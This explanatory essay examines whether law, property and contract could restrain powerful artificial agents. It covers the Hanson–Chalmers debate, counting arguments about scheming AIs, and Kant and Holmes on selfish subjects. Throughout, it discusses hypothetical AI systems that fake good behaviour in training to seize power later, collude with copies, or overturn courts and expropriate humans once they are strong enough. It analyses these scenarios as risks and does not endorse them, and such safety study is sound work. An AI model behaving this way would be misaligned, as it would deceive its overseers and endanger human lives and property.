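# Could law made for humans keep the peace among very different artificial agents?

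## The question and the dispute it came from

Property, contract and courts keep order among people who disagree about almost everything else. Since the late 2000s, economists, philosophers and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have argued over whether the same institutions could keep order among artificial agents with aims very unlike human ones, and whether humans could live safely beside such agents. The economist Robin Hanson thinks both are possible, and that people should worry more about sharing a law with future machines than about sharing values with them. The philosopher David Chalmers doubts that law would restrain machines much more powerful than humans unless their values were already suitable. Hanson and Chalmers debated this between 2009 and 2012, and later writers have split in much the same way.

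### What law does

Keeping the peace means maintaining a lasting state in which agents settle their conflicts through trade, contract and courts rather than force or theft. Law begins by deciding who controls what. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) gives the example of Taney, who owns a cabbage patch, and his bigger neighbour Marshall, who wants a cabbage. Marshall gets it unless the state steps in. Declaring the patch to be Taney's changes nothing unless somebody is also ready to stop Marshall. Common ownership needs enforcement too. If Marshall has grown communal cabbages and refuses to share them, Taney's right to a portion protects him only as far as the state is willing to enforce it.

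The state can protect Taney with what Calabresi and Melamed call a property rule, which lets Marshall have the cabbage only by buying it at a price Taney accepts. It can instead use a liability rule, which lets Marshall take or destroy the cabbage and then pay a sum that a public body sets. Ordinary ownership works mostly by property rules, while tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm, works mostly by liability rules, since a careless driver cannot bargain beforehand with everyone he might hit.

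Contract law makes promises costly to break. Salib and Goldstein (2026) show how this works in an ordinary sale in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a law-review article that argues for giving advanced AI systems property and contract rights. The buyer can pay or not, and the seller can deliver or not. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the buyer's benefit first and the seller's second, in arbitrary units.

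| What the two do | No court | A court enforces the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Neither performs | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Seller delivers, buyer does not pay | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Buyer pays, seller does not deliver | 0, 5 | 2, 2 |
| Both perform | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

Without a court, the buyer does better by not paying, whatever the seller does. She gets 5 instead of 3 if the goods arrive, and 1 instead of 0 if they do not. The seller faces the same temptation, so neither performs and each ends with 1. That outcome is an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no party gains by departing alone. If there is a court, a buyer who keeps both the goods and her money faces a suit and has to pay roughly the agreed price plus some of the litigation costs, which reduces her 5 to 2. A loss that someone imposes for breaking a rule is a sanction. With the sanction in place, the buyer does better by paying in both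 cases and the seller does better by delivering, so the new equilibrium is an honest sale worth 3 to each, even though neither party has become kinder.

Contract law depends on property and tort law. A seller who cannot own money gains nothing from a sale, because anyone may take the proceeds. And if one side may freely injure the other, its offers start to look like threats. Salib and Goldstein point to early modern Portugal, where inquisitors targeted the wealthiest Jewish merchants to extort their fortunes. Foreigners could not collect debts from partners the Inquisition had imprisoned, so they grew reluctant to do business with any Portuguese merchants.

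All this works only if a party in breach has something the court can take and minds losing it, and if the court is strong enough to take it. These conditions usually hold among humans, but Salib and Goldstein give two cases where they fail. In the first, an AI system already expects its owner to switch it off, so the threat of a penalty barely deters it because it has little more to lose. The second is a contract between humans and powerful AI systems never to attack each other. Private law can enforce a trade of a new vaccine for computing time, but it could not enforce this contract. If the AI systems broke it and won, no court would remain in which to sue, and if humans broke it and won, no claimant would remain.

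Under the law that Salib and Goldstein describe, AI systems have no property or legal obligations, and they belong to the companies that make them. A company may keep whatever its system earns, forbid it to deal with others, or delete it. But almost every legal system already lets corporations, which are also non-human, own property, make contracts and sue, so the proposal to give AI systems such rights has a precedent in form. Whether these rights would keep the peace depends on what the AI systems are like.

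### Agents, moral agents and two kinds of peace

An agent is anything that pursues goals by choosing among actions, whether or not it is conscious. The buyer and seller in the table need only be agents. Salib and Goldstein set aside the question of AI consciousness because their argument requires only that AI systems respond to incentives in light of their goals, which observers can check from their behaviour.

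A moral agent can also recognise a duty and act on it for its own sake, not only to avoid a penalty. A moral agent who finds a wallet in an empty street may return it because it belongs to another person. An agent without that capacity would return it only if it expected a reward or suspected a camera. Most adult humans are moral agents at least some of the time, so human history offers little evidence of what penalties achieve on their own.

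*The Singularity* (2010), Chalmers's main contribution to the dispute, considers whether any sufficiently intelligent agent would also be moral. David Hume thought that a perfectly rational being could still want anything. Immanuel Kant thought that a fully rational being would also be fully moral. If Kant was right, and if intelligence brings the kind of rationality he meant, then machines far more intelligent than humans should also behave far better, and law could restrain them easily. Chalmers leans towards Hume but does not claim to be certain. He adds that the Kantian hope could fail in several ways, even for someone who finds it attractive. For example, an agent might be intelligent without being rational, or Kant's "rationality" might already include morality. Hume's view is the one to plan for when asking whether law could restrain very different minds, because it is the harder case.

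The word "peace" also has two meanings here. Peace among the agents is order between the artificial agents themselves, whatever happens to humans. Peace with humans is order that also protects human lives and property. The first can exist without the second. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that building superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, make this point in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine two AI systems agreeing that neither will touch the other's things without first negotiating a trade. That agreement would not require either system to treat the Earth's resources as belonging to humans. They also argue that one system would not distrust the other for robbing humans, just as a farmer's neighbour does not think him a thief for collecting eggs from his hens.

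Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that the question of peace among the agents will arise. One system might get so far ahead that it controls everything, or several might merge or jointly build a single successor to represent their combined goals. They call this hard to predict. Any argument about law among artificial agents depends on there being several of them, with separate aims and comparable strength. Peace with humans raises the further difficulty that humans may not be comparably strong.

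### The exchange between Hanson and Chalmers

Hanson had made some of his case in *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), an essay for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. He observed that few of the differences between people lead to war. Nobody fears that short people will murder tall people in their sleep, because the two groups trade, make friends and marry. Wars break out between nations and ethnic groups that live largely apart. He concluded that robots well integrated into the human economy would be unlikely to exterminate anyone. However, the essay's robots were mainly emulations, computer models of particular human brains scanned in detail. Hanson expected them to gossip, form coalitions and fall in love, as the original humans did. They are therefore poor stand-ins for agents with very different aims, and he needed a further argument for those.

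He offered one in 2009, shortly after that year's Singularity Summit, a conference on machine intelligence where Chalmers spoke. Hanson had asked his law and economics students what sort of robots they wanted in the future, and most wanted weak, short-lived, low-status ones. Experts at a workshop after the conference were more willing to accept powerful robots, if the robots had the right values. Hanson thought both groups were focusing on the wrong thing.

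Hanson suggested imagining that you had to leave your country and pick another. You would want a place where people paid for your skills, sold you good things cheaply and did not rob or kill you. You would hardly look for stupid and sickly inhabitants so that you could rank above them, or choose by comparing answers to a survey of values. While robots are not vastly more capable than humans, the same preferences should apply to them, so the best robots to trade with are capable and law-abiding. Once robots far surpass humans, the better comparison is choosing a country to retire to, because a retired person has few skills to sell and depends mainly on the locals' respect for property. Hanson argued that if the robots used one law both among themselves and towards humans, human savings could buy a comfortable if marginal place in a very rich world.

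The retirement comparison makes the disagreement easy to see because it applies only if the law covers humans. Someone who retires abroad can choose a country whose law already covers foreigners. Humans would not have that choice. They would have to get machines to adopt a law that covered humans, or to keep one that already did, and the comparison does not explain what would make the machines do so. It does show that a person can live well among strangers with different values once such a law is in place.

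Chalmers gave priority to the values of intelligent machines. In his 2010 paper he argued that machines of human-level intelligence would probably lead to machines more intelligent than any human, and these in turn to superintelligence, which he pictured as being as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. By a system's "values" he meant its goals, desires and preferences, very broadly understood, though he allowed that even these terms might be too human for such foreign minds. He wrote that if a powerful system ever had the wrong values, humans could expect disaster, as judged by their own values. A system that prized scientific progress and was merely indifferent to human existence would be enough to cause this, since in the long run nothing would make the world meet a standard that its most powerful inhabitant did not care about.

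Hanson responded in April 2010 with a blog post, *Seek Peace, Not Values*. He compared the fear of robots with the fear of foreigners and found three possible grounds for it. One is the old fear of strangers, which made sense when people could keep the peace only with those they knew. Trade, contract, law and treaties have since made peace possible among people who look, talk and act differently. Hanson wrote that others can use these methods without sharing human values, as long as they are "similar enough" to know what equilibrium behaviour to expect and to speak languages that humans can translate.

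The first of those two requirements is more demanding than it sounds. In the sale above, the honest outcome holds because each side can predict that the other will perform and that the court will act if it does not. Hanson's argument would not cover an agent that could not form such expectations, or about whom others could not form them, even if people could translate its speech well. Even an agent that understands a legal system perfectly may see that it would do better by overthrowing the system.

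Hanson's second ground for fear was that richer newcomers would outbid humans for scarce things, such as houses with a view of the sea. He argued that different values would help here, because newcomers who prefer mountains leave the coast alone. A person with this fear should therefore hope for neighbours whose tastes differ from his own. This argument works less well for resources that serve almost any purpose. Chalmers mentions space and energy as resources over which humans and machines might compete, and Salib and Goldstein note that an AI system needs computing power whatever its goal. To the fear that humans would be outbid to the point of starvation, Hanson replied that modest savings today, together with secure property rights tomorrow, could support many descendants. He mentioned that horses did very badly when cars replaced them. Horses had neither savings nor property rights,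 however, and the dispute is over whether humans would keep theirs.

That left war and theft, which Hanson took seriously. He thought modern societies have reduced both mainly by finding better ways to make commitments and monitor important acts, and that sympathy for distant people has played little part. If so, the way to reduce the danger from machines is to improve those methods further. He complained that Chalmers had given no reason to fear robots beyond these three, or to think that different values caused the trouble.

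The published version of Chalmers's paper gives a reason in a footnote on Hanson's 2009 argument. He writes that a system much more powerful than humans, with sufficiently different values, will have little incentive to obey human laws. It may have laws of its own, but these might protect humans no better than human laws protect ants. The footnote combines two separate worries. The first, about incentives, applies to any law that one side is too powerful to fear. The second is about whom the law protects. An orderly society of machines could flourish without protecting humans, in which case the agents would be at peace with one another but not with humans.

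Hanson wrote a longer comment for a 2012 symposium in the journal that had published Chalmers's paper. He now argued that Chalmers had described an old conflict under a new name. Generations that are alive together compete for resources, and older people also want the young to keep up their loyalties and customs after they die. Parents and pensioners have always faced successors who would one day be stronger than they were. Hanson's remedy, which he also posted in *Chalmers Reply #2*, was strong legal enforcement of two kinds of contract. Retirement contracts would let an older generation save for the years when it can no longer earn. Bequest contracts would let it pay a younger generation to preserve particular loyalties, and interest on long-held savings might make this affordable.

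He also proposed a mechanism that would hold the stronger party to these terms. If societies enforce such contracts simply and consistently over a long period, all other contracts come to depend on the practice. Later generations would then hesitate to cheat the old, for fear of undermining arrangements they need themselves. This is the most important step in Hanson's case, because it gives machines a selfish reason to respect human property even after humans have become weak. It works only if breaking faith with humans would weaken trust among the machines, and Yudkowsky and Soares deny that it would with their example of the farmer and the hens. Human practice at the time also fell short of what the remedy required. Hanson acknowledged that courts enforce few conditions on bequests, because people dislike letting the dead control the living, and that crime, fraud, taxes and inflation sometimes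 leave pensioners with less than they were promised.

Later in the same symposium, in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers argued that the comparison with generations fails because the difference in power between humans and machines that surpass them is enormous and has no parallel between old and young people. Given this difference, he wrote, it is far from clear that humans would have enough to offer such systems to outweigh what the systems could gain by taking another path, or that the systems would have much incentive to respect the existing human legal system.

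He then argued that both problems depend on what the systems want. If their values and motives are similar enough to ours, humans may have something to offer the machines, and the machines may have reason to care about legal stability. He doubted even this, given what has tended to happen when human societies invaded the lands of indigenous peoples. If their values and motives are different, there is little reason to think that conclusions from evidence about humans will apply to them. So anyone who takes Hanson's approach must still make sure that the values of AI systems fall within an appropriate range.

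The last argument is the strongest of the three. Hanson's confidence came from a long record of trade and law among strangers, all of whom were human. But the treatment of ants and of indigenous peoples is also evidence about humans. If human history can't show that alien minds would keep the peace, these examples can't show that they would break it. Chalmers can fairly reply that he needs less from his examples than Hanson does, because a possible disaster is enough to justify caution, while a plan for safety needs a reason to expect success. That reply leaves open how likely the disaster is, and "far from clear" does not mean that law would fail.

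### Concessions and what remained open

Both men conceded more than the titles and slogans of the exchange suggest. After readers misunderstood his April post, Hanson added a note denying he had said that humans have nothing to fear from robots, or that "their values make no difference". He complained that preoccupation with the overall gap between human and robot values distracts people from worrying effectively. He recommended two priorities instead. People and robots should live intermingled, so that alliances of interest include members of both groups. They should also use the same or similar institutions for disputes within and between the groups, with as few formal differences in treatment as possible. In 2009 he had already conceded that immigrants in large numbers might vote to overturn the law under which the natives prosper, or might revolt if they were unhappy enough. By 2012 he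 accepted, citing Chalmers's footnote, that enforcing contracts would not work in every scenario.

Chalmers never said that shaping values was a reliable alternative. Ideally, he thought, a system would come with a mathematical proof that it and all its successors would keep benign values, but he considered it optimistic to expect the first superhuman machines to come about that way. Without such a proof, good values in one generation of machines might not survive into the next. A system facing a crisis, for example, might build a powerful successor in a hurry and get its values slightly wrong. Hanson emphasized this weakness, and enforcing contracts looked to him far easier and safer than the controls needed even to attempt such a proof. The comparison has some force, but it is only a weak argument for contracts, because the proof might be impossible and enforcing contracts could be easier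 and still not work.

Hanson and Chalmers ended the dispute closer together than they began. Hanson required machines to be similar enough to humans to use human methods of keeping the peace, and Chalmers required their values to lie within an appropriate range. Neither required machines to want what humans want. They still disagreed about how wide the acceptable range is and whether a great advantage in power puts an agent outside it.

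Newer work has not closed that gap. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) extend Hanson's side, arguing that markets and democratic government can adapt to a far future that includes AI systems as economic and political actors, though perhaps only after radical changes to the institutions. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that humans would lack both the abilities that would make them worth trading with and the strength to defend their property. In the exchange of 2009 to 2012, Hanson said that law can restrain a mind only if its dealings are predictable and its speech can be translated. Chalmers in effect added that the mind must have a reason to prefer the law to the alternatives. Neither Hanson nor Chalmers worked out a full list of such traits or estimated how many of the agents that people might actually build would have them.

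## Why the number of possible minds does not settle it

According to one argument, possible minds are so numerous and varied that institutions made for humans would almost certainly fail among nonhuman ones. This argument seems to make both the list and the estimate unnecessary. Its picture of possible minds comes from Yudkowsky's *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (2008), a short essay on why nobody should try to predict what "AIs" in general will do.

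Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine a map of every way a mind could work. All humans fit into a tiny dot, because members of a sexually reproducing species cannot differ much and all humans share one brain architecture. Around the dot are minds that may be far cleverer than humans but that humans would still recognise as people. A wider region holds whatever those minds might grow into, and everything else lies beyond it. The term "artificial intelligence" refers to no particular part of this map, and he compares it to a word for everything that isn't a duck. To show how large the space is, he counts only the minds that somebody could specify in a trillion bits or fewer. Each extra bit doubles the possibilities, so the number of such minds has about 300 billion digits.

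The essay does not discuss courts or contracts, but its argument easily extends to them. Human institutions developed by trial and error among people, and they rely on features that no statute mentions because every party had them. Prison, for example, works on a being with one body that it cannot leave, and a fine works on a being that wants money for something. If nearly all possible minds lack at least one such feature, a law fitted to humans should fail for almost all other minds. *On owning galaxies*, an essay on whether today's property could survive superintelligence, argues in this way that many of the goals a superintelligence might have would lead it to wipe humans out, and that property rights are even more fragile than human survival.

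Hanson repeated his view that humans and machines face an old conflict between generations in a reply to the AI-risk writers Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. A reader made the same point against him in a comment on a repost of that reply, *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*, using a stock phrase: "You have no idea how BIG mindspace is." The reader wrote that human generations have quarrelled over gods and enemies, but not over whether to turn the Earth and its occupants into computing material.

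### From possible minds to the minds that people build

Yudkowsky is more cautious than this use of his map suggests. Because there are so many possible designs, a claim that every mind does something has an enormous number of chances to be false, and a claim that at least one mind does it has just as many chances to be true. He therefore warns against saying that all minds do a thing or that none do. At least one possible mind would defy any legal system and at least one would keep every contract it signed, but this doesn't show how common such minds are or how often a laboratory would produce one. Inferring that would take a list of the traits that law requires and a probability for each part of the map.

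An example invented for this report, with made-up figures, shows how much depends on the probabilities. Suppose that designs differ in 30 yes-or-no traits, which gives 2<sup>30</sup>, or about 1.07 billion, possible designs. Suppose also that law can restrain only designs with ten particular traits, and that the other 20 traits make no difference. About a million designs (2<sup>20</sup>) then qualify, or one in 1,024. If every design were equally likely, one picked at random would nearly always be one that law could not restrain.

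Builders choose designs deliberately, not at random. Suppose they try to secure each of the ten traits and succeed 99 times in 100, and that success with one trait is independent of success with the others. The chance that a design has all ten is then 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 90%. If builders succeed with one of the ten only half the time, the chance drops to 0.99<sup>9</sup> × 0.5, or about 46%.

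| How the designs come about | Share that law can restrain | Exceptions expected among 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Blind draw, every design equally likely | 0.1% | 999 |
| Builders secure each needed trait 99% of the time | 90% | 96 |
| The same, but one needed trait only 50% of the time | 46% | 543 |

Adding 30 more traits that have no bearing on law expands the space of possible designs a billionfold, to 2<sup>60</sup>, but the number of suitable designs grows by the same factor, so every figure in the table stays the same. The size of the space affects the answer only if the added traits are ones that law needs.

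Even then, its effect depends on how designs come about. If law needed all 30 of the original traits, about one random design in a billion would be suitable, instead of one in a thousand. But builders who secured each trait 99% of the time would still get all 30 in 74% of cases.

The result depends little on assuming that the traits fail independently. If failures on the ten traits always came together, 99% of designs would be suitable, and if they never overlapped, 90% would be. The result depends much more on the 99% success rate for each trait, which is purely an assumption. If builders secured one trait only half the time, at most 50% of designs would be suitable, however well they did with the other nine. A pessimist therefore has a stronger argument in naming one necessary trait that is hard to secure than in citing the number of possible minds. Chalmers did roughly this when he doubted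 that a much more powerful system would have any reason to prefer the law to its alternatives.

### Counting arguments in AI research

AI researchers have disputed the same inference in debating whether training might produce a schemer, a model that behaves well during training in order to gain power later. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent, adjusts a network's numerical settings in many small steps, each of which tends to improve the network's score.

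Joe Carlsmith set out the counting argument for schemers in his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*. Suppose trainers reward a model for collecting gold coins. To score well without scheming, a model must want something fairly specific, such as coins, something that closely tracks coins, or the reward itself. A schemer could want almost anything, as long as playing along now would help it later. More possible schemers than non-schemers would therefore score well, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

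This argument is better than one that relies on the number of possible minds alone, because it counts only models that have already passed a test. Carlsmith illustrates the weaker argument with a joke he first heard from Ben Garfinkel: most arrangements of car parts are not a car, so building a car must be very difficult.

Even so, Carlsmith did not accept the strict form of the argument, which assumes that training is equally likely to pick any individual model. He saw no good reason to think so. Even if a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, someone who prefers Mexican food may still eat it tonight.

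He also worked through an invented case in which there are 2<sup>100</sup> schemer-like goals for every other goal, and each step of training can halve the number of candidates. A hundred steps could then cancel the imbalance, and his informal understanding was that a very large training run might have more than a million. He kept a "hazy" version of the counting argument, which is that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves real weight until somebody explains why training would avoid it. He called this version unprincipled, though it was the one that influenced his view. In *Summing up “Scheming AIs” (Section 5)* he judged that a fairly large part of the overall case for expecting schemers depends on some form of counting.

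Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answered with a parody. Researchers had trained a network on 992 of the 100 million possible addition problems with four-digit numbers. A network can get those 992 right and give any answers to the rest. The share of possible answer sets that get most of the rest right is so small that standard high-precision software rounded it to zero. The network nonetheless learned to add, although by the counting argument it should have memorised its examples and failed on new ones.

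Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do badly on new data. These networks were nearly perfect on the training examples but scored below 53% on new ones, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training passed close to these networks but arrived at a network that scored 98.5%.

Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, the rule that someone with no reason to favour any outcome should treat all outcomes as equally likely. They reject the rule and put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously in future systems at perhaps 0.1% or less. Their parody refutes the step from "more numerous" to "more likely", which is enough to defeat the simple argument from the map. But it does not support a figure as low as 0.1%, because refuting an argument for a danger does not show that the danger is unlikely.

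Critics of Belrose and Pope replied that the parody should count settings of a network rather than input-output tables. Far more settings produce a simple rule than a complicated one, so counting them would lead one to expect addition. The same weighting might still favour schemers, because "have some goal or other and play along" is a short recipe. Another participant in the discussion beneath Belrose and Pope's essay asked what the counting then adds. If simplicity makes some outcomes far more likely than others, the conclusion depends on those likelihoods rather than on the number of possible outcomes. That objection seems right. A defender can still call this a counting argument, but its conclusion now rests on a claim about training that someone has to test.

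Both sides cite the same experiment. Researchers trained an agent in a video game whose coin always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives this as an example of a system that draws the wrong general lesson from its training. A critic of counting arguments, commenting on Belrose and Pope's essay, noted that the problem went away once the researchers varied the coin's position in a couple of per cent of training episodes. The agent could conceivably have learned the same range of goals in both runs, and a small change in the data determined which one it learned.

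### What writers have added since 2024

*Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post of May 2026, goes further and denies that "a random mind" has a definite meaning. It uses an old puzzle named after the mathematician Joseph Bertrand, in which an equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle and someone draws a random chord, a straight line between two points of the circle. The problem is to find how likely the chord is to be longer than a side of the triangle.

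- Choosing the chord's two ends at random gives one third.
- Choosing a random point on a radius, and drawing the chord through it at a right angle, gives one half.
- Choosing the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle gives one quarter.

Each method treats all its possibilities as equally likely, and the answers differ because the methods list different possibilities.

The 30-trait example has the same weakness. If we describe one of the ten needed traits, such as the ability to keep a promise, as five smaller abilities that are all necessary, the number of needed traits rises from ten to 14. The share of suitable designs under a blind draw then falls from one in 1,024 to one in 16,384. But the new description doesn't change any mind or the builders' chance of producing an agent that keeps promises.

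A commenter on the post argued that friendly minds make up a tiny share of almost any list of possible minds, unless somebody writes very specific information into the probabilities. The post's author replied that very few of the sets of DNA that would yield a creature at least as clever as a mouse would yield one with legs, yet a selection process that reliably produces legs turned out not to be very hard to create. The author added that nobody knows how hard it is to create a process that reliably produces minds that don't kill people. On this account, counting possible minds provides some evidence, but the evidence is weaker the less the count reflects how developers actually make the systems. The commenter agreed that the outcome depends almost entirely on how the details of training change the odds, so the two disagreed less than their starting positions suggested.

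SE Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, draws a harsher parallel with creationists, who count the possible sequences of a protein, note how few work, and conclude that evolution could never have found them. The parallel shows the same missing step, since evolution does not pick sequences at random. It is less help in judging whether commercial and legal pressure will produce powerful agents that law can restrain, because biologists can see that selection produced working proteins, but nobody has yet seen what this pressure will produce.

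Yudkowsky and Soares still use a form of the argument. In their online supplement, *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was...* describes an AI that has learned to paint a barn red. The AI may care about smooth arm movements, approving looks, bright colours or a mix of all of these, because any of them would get the barn painted. In *If AIs are trained on human data...*, also in the supplement, they grant that training on human writing makes human-like concerns astronomically more likely, but maintain that the odds are still astronomically bad.

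The argument from the number of possible minds is about whether a machine would care about love, friendship and kindness in just the way that humans mean those words. Law requires much less of those it governs. A painter who works only for the pleasure of bright colours can still own paint, want more of it and fear losing it to a creditor, and commercial law deals every day with people whose motives nobody has examined. A wide range of possible goals is therefore a stronger objection to giving machines human values than to governing them by law. It is still an objection to governing them by law if most of those goals would lead a strong enough agent to overturn the courts.

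The essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no theory of alien preferences that data could refute. The criticism is fair against any argument that rests only on the number of possible goals. Work on the training process is less open to it, but the results so far do not clearly favour either side. According to *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a paper on how data shapes what networks learn, training can settle on a simple and dangerous pattern even when only the right behaviour would fit the data perfectly. Selection may therefore favour dangerous patterns, in which case the builders' 99% in the example would be far too high. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rates one way a system could acquire undesirable long-term goals as "very unlikely to plausible", depending on the system's learning biases and the setting in which people use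 it.

### What variety does show

The pessimist's best reply is to drop the claim about most minds and argue only that variety makes exceptions more likely and weakens any inference from human cases.

Exceptions remain even when builders do well. If law can restrain about 90% of agents, a population of 1,000 still contains about 96 that it cannot. For an even chance of no exceptions among 1,000 agents, builders could fail on each of the ten traits no more than about seven times in 100,000. Human societies live with a fair number of thieves, so 96 exceptions would not necessarily end the peace, but one might if it were strong enough.

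Software adds a difficulty that human populations do not have, because many agents can be copies of one design. If all 1,000 agents are copies, the average number of exceptions is still 96, but there is about a nine in ten chance that none of them are exceptions and about a one in ten chance that all of them are.

Chalmers had already argued that conclusions from evidence about humans may not apply to machines with different values. The map helps explain why. Every society in which contracts have worked consisted of people with similar bodies, lifespans, fears and attachments. A doctor whose patients all took the same two drugs together cannot tell which drug cured them. Similarly, we cannot tell from the human record alone whether courts kept the peace through penalties or through some feature that all the parties shared.

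Hanson's answer to this is the right kind because it concerns which minds will exist. According to an essay in Carlsmith's series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Hanson expects AI systems to think and act roughly like humans because people will design them to fill roles that humans now fill. He also expects legal and social incentives to constrain them as they constrain humans. If he is right, most of the agents that actually exist would be similar to humans. Carlsmith finds the case under-argued. He thinks Hanson moves too quickly from training for the human economy to values relevantly like human ones, and too readily assumes that the incentives would still bind AI systems if they held most of the hard power.

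The trait example does not cover Carlsmith's second doubt, because an agent's power depends on its situation and can change while its design stays the same. An agent with all ten traits might obey the law for years and stop when it no longer had anything to fear.

An optimist cannot resolve these difficulties by pointing to one law-abiding design. Human minds are already an example, since humans obey the law often enough, and Yudkowsky's own reasoning gives reason to expect others. A working artificial example would prove more, because people can copy software. If everybody used one reliable design, the other possible designs would hardly matter. But the optimist would still have to show that the design is reliable when it has a chance to break the law and win, and that nobody has both the means and a motive to build something else.

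### The four premises

A full argument that law would keep the peace has to establish four things.

1. A definite set of traits is enough for law to restrain an agent. These are the required traits.
2. A large enough share of the agents that people actually build have them.
3. Order survives the agents that lack them, and it survives large shifts of power.
4. The law goes on protecting humans.

The first three claims together would be enough for peace among the agents, but peace with humans also requires the fourth. Someone who expects law to fail needs to refute only one of these claims, but pointing out how many kinds of minds are possible doesn't refute any of them.

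Evidence about which traits are required can come from legal philosophy, formal models and cases where an agent lacks only one of the listed traits. If a kind of agent with no conscience reliably paid its debts, conscience would not be required. The list would be incomplete if the courts could not restrain an agent that had every trait on it and was no stronger than the other agents.

Researchers would have to measure what share of actual agents have the traits. The best evidence would be how real systems behave when they would gain by breaking a rule and nobody seems to be watching. If a system passed 1,000 independent trials without a violation, one could say with 95% confidence that it breaks the rule less than about 0.3% of the time in similar situations. That result might not extend to other situations, because the system may behave well for reasons that will not hold there. *Superintelligence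 and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for doing what the trainer wants, while the system's reasons remain largely unknown. Evidence about what customers, insurers and governments would accept also matters, because their acceptance affects which designs people will build and keep using.

Whether order survives exceptions depends on how many there are, how strong they are and whether they act together. Researchers can vary each of these in models to find the point at which honest dealing stops being worthwhile. They can also study historical cases in which one party to a legal order suddenly became much stronger than the rest. If order held only while the parties were roughly equal, that would support the premise for a while but would be little evidence about a future in which some agents become much stronger than others.

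Whether humans stay protected depends on what agents would learn from seeing humans lose their property. Expropriation means taking a whole group's property by force or by a change of law. Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that if a coalition of superhuman AIs expropriated humans, each member would have to wonder whether it might be next. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *If Anyone Builds It* that AI systems may be able to inspect one another's minds, and so would not need to infer trustworthiness from how a partner treats humans. If Assadi is right, past seizures of a weak group's property should have made members of the strong group less willing to lend to and invest with one another, and artificial agents that watch a partner cheat a human should become warier of that partner. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, trust within the strong group should hardly change, as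 long as its members can tell who is next.

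## What philosophers of law say a legal order needs from its subjects

Philosophers studied the first of these premises, about which traits an agent needs for law to restrain it, long before anyone had machines in mind. Several tested their answers on imaginary beings, including rational devils, creatures too weak to fight back, and people with impenetrable shells. They disagree mainly about whether anyone in a legal order needs a conscience and how equal in strength its members must be.

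### Kant's devils and Holmes's bad man

Kant argued in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), his essay on how to end war between states, that somebody who lives beside others under no common law already wrongs them, because nothing protects them from him. They may compel him to join them in a legal order or to move away. Kant held that all people who can influence one another must live under some constitution.

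Kant argued that even a nation of devils could solve the problem of founding a state, provided that they could reason. He was answering the many people who thought a republic, which he considered the best constitution, would suit only angels. The devils all need general laws to preserve themselves, although each would secretly like to be exempt. The constitution has to set their selfish wishes against one another so that they cancel out and the devils behave in public as if they had no bad intentions. As evidence, Kant noted that even badly organised existing states came close to right conduct outwardly, which he did not attribute to their citizens' morals. In his view, a people acquires good morals only after it has a good constitution.

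The first half of this argument holds up well. Every devil is better off if all obey than if none do, just as both parties in Salib and Goldstein's sale do better when a court enforces the contract. But Kant never described a constitution that would make the devils obey. He wrote that the problem must have a solution because it requires only arranging the devils' motives, not improving them morally. That is a reason to look for a solution, but it doesn't prove that one exists.

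The difficulty is that if everyone is a devil, devils must staff the courts and the police. The judge will sell verdicts, and the police captain will rob the people he guards whenever he gains by it. An inspector could watch them both, but she is a devil too, and so is anyone appointed to watch her.

The devils could instead watch one another in a circle. The inspector could keep half of every bribe she exposes, the judge could dismiss the captain for theft, and the taxpayers who fund all three could withhold their money and hire replacements. Each official would then have a selfish reason to catch the others. This arrangement fails if the three officials agree to split the takings and are together strong enough to collect taxes by force. So a state of devils could work, but only if every group strong enough to overpower the rest is too large or too distrustful to conspire.

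Artificial agents might find that harder to arrange. Copies of the same design may trust one another more readily than devils would. Agents that could inspect one another's minds, as Yudkowsky and Soares imagine, could check that a fellow conspirator meant to keep its word. But honest officials could use the same inspections to find conspiracies, if they could make everyone submit to them.

Kant thought that in practice a legal order has to begin with force, not with the devils agreeing on a constitution, and that whoever held the force was unlikely to let the people choose their laws. His argument is therefore much more about whether selfish beings could maintain a legal order than about how they would come to have one.

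Oliver Wendell Holmes, an American judge, made a more modest claim in *The Path of the Law* (1897). He advised an audience of lawyers to work out what the law is by looking at it as a "bad man" would. The bad man cares nothing for his neighbours' ethical rules, but he wants to keep his money and stay out of jail. For him a legal duty is a prediction that a court will make him suffer if he does, or fails to do, a certain thing. His duty to keep a contract, for example, is a prediction that he will have to pay damages if he breaks it.

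Part of this account is encouraging for a law that has to cover very different minds. Holmes insisted that a contract depends on what the parties said, not on whether they meant the same thing by it. His example is a written contract to deliver a lecture, with no date given. One party assumes the lecture will happen within a week, and the other assumes it will happen whenever he is ready. The court holds them both to a "reasonable time", which neither had in mind. Two agents with quite different ideas of a bargain could do business under this rule, as long as both could predict how a court would read the words.

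Holmes's bad man is a less reassuring model for very rich or very powerful agents. Holmes pointed out that such a man sees no difference between a fine and a tax on the same act, so if he wants the result and can afford the fine, he will pay it. He also obeys only because the public force is much stronger than he is. Holmes recalled Louis Agassiz saying that a German population would revolt if the price of a glass of beer rose by two cents. Holmes said a statute raising the price that much would be empty words, because nobody could enforce it.

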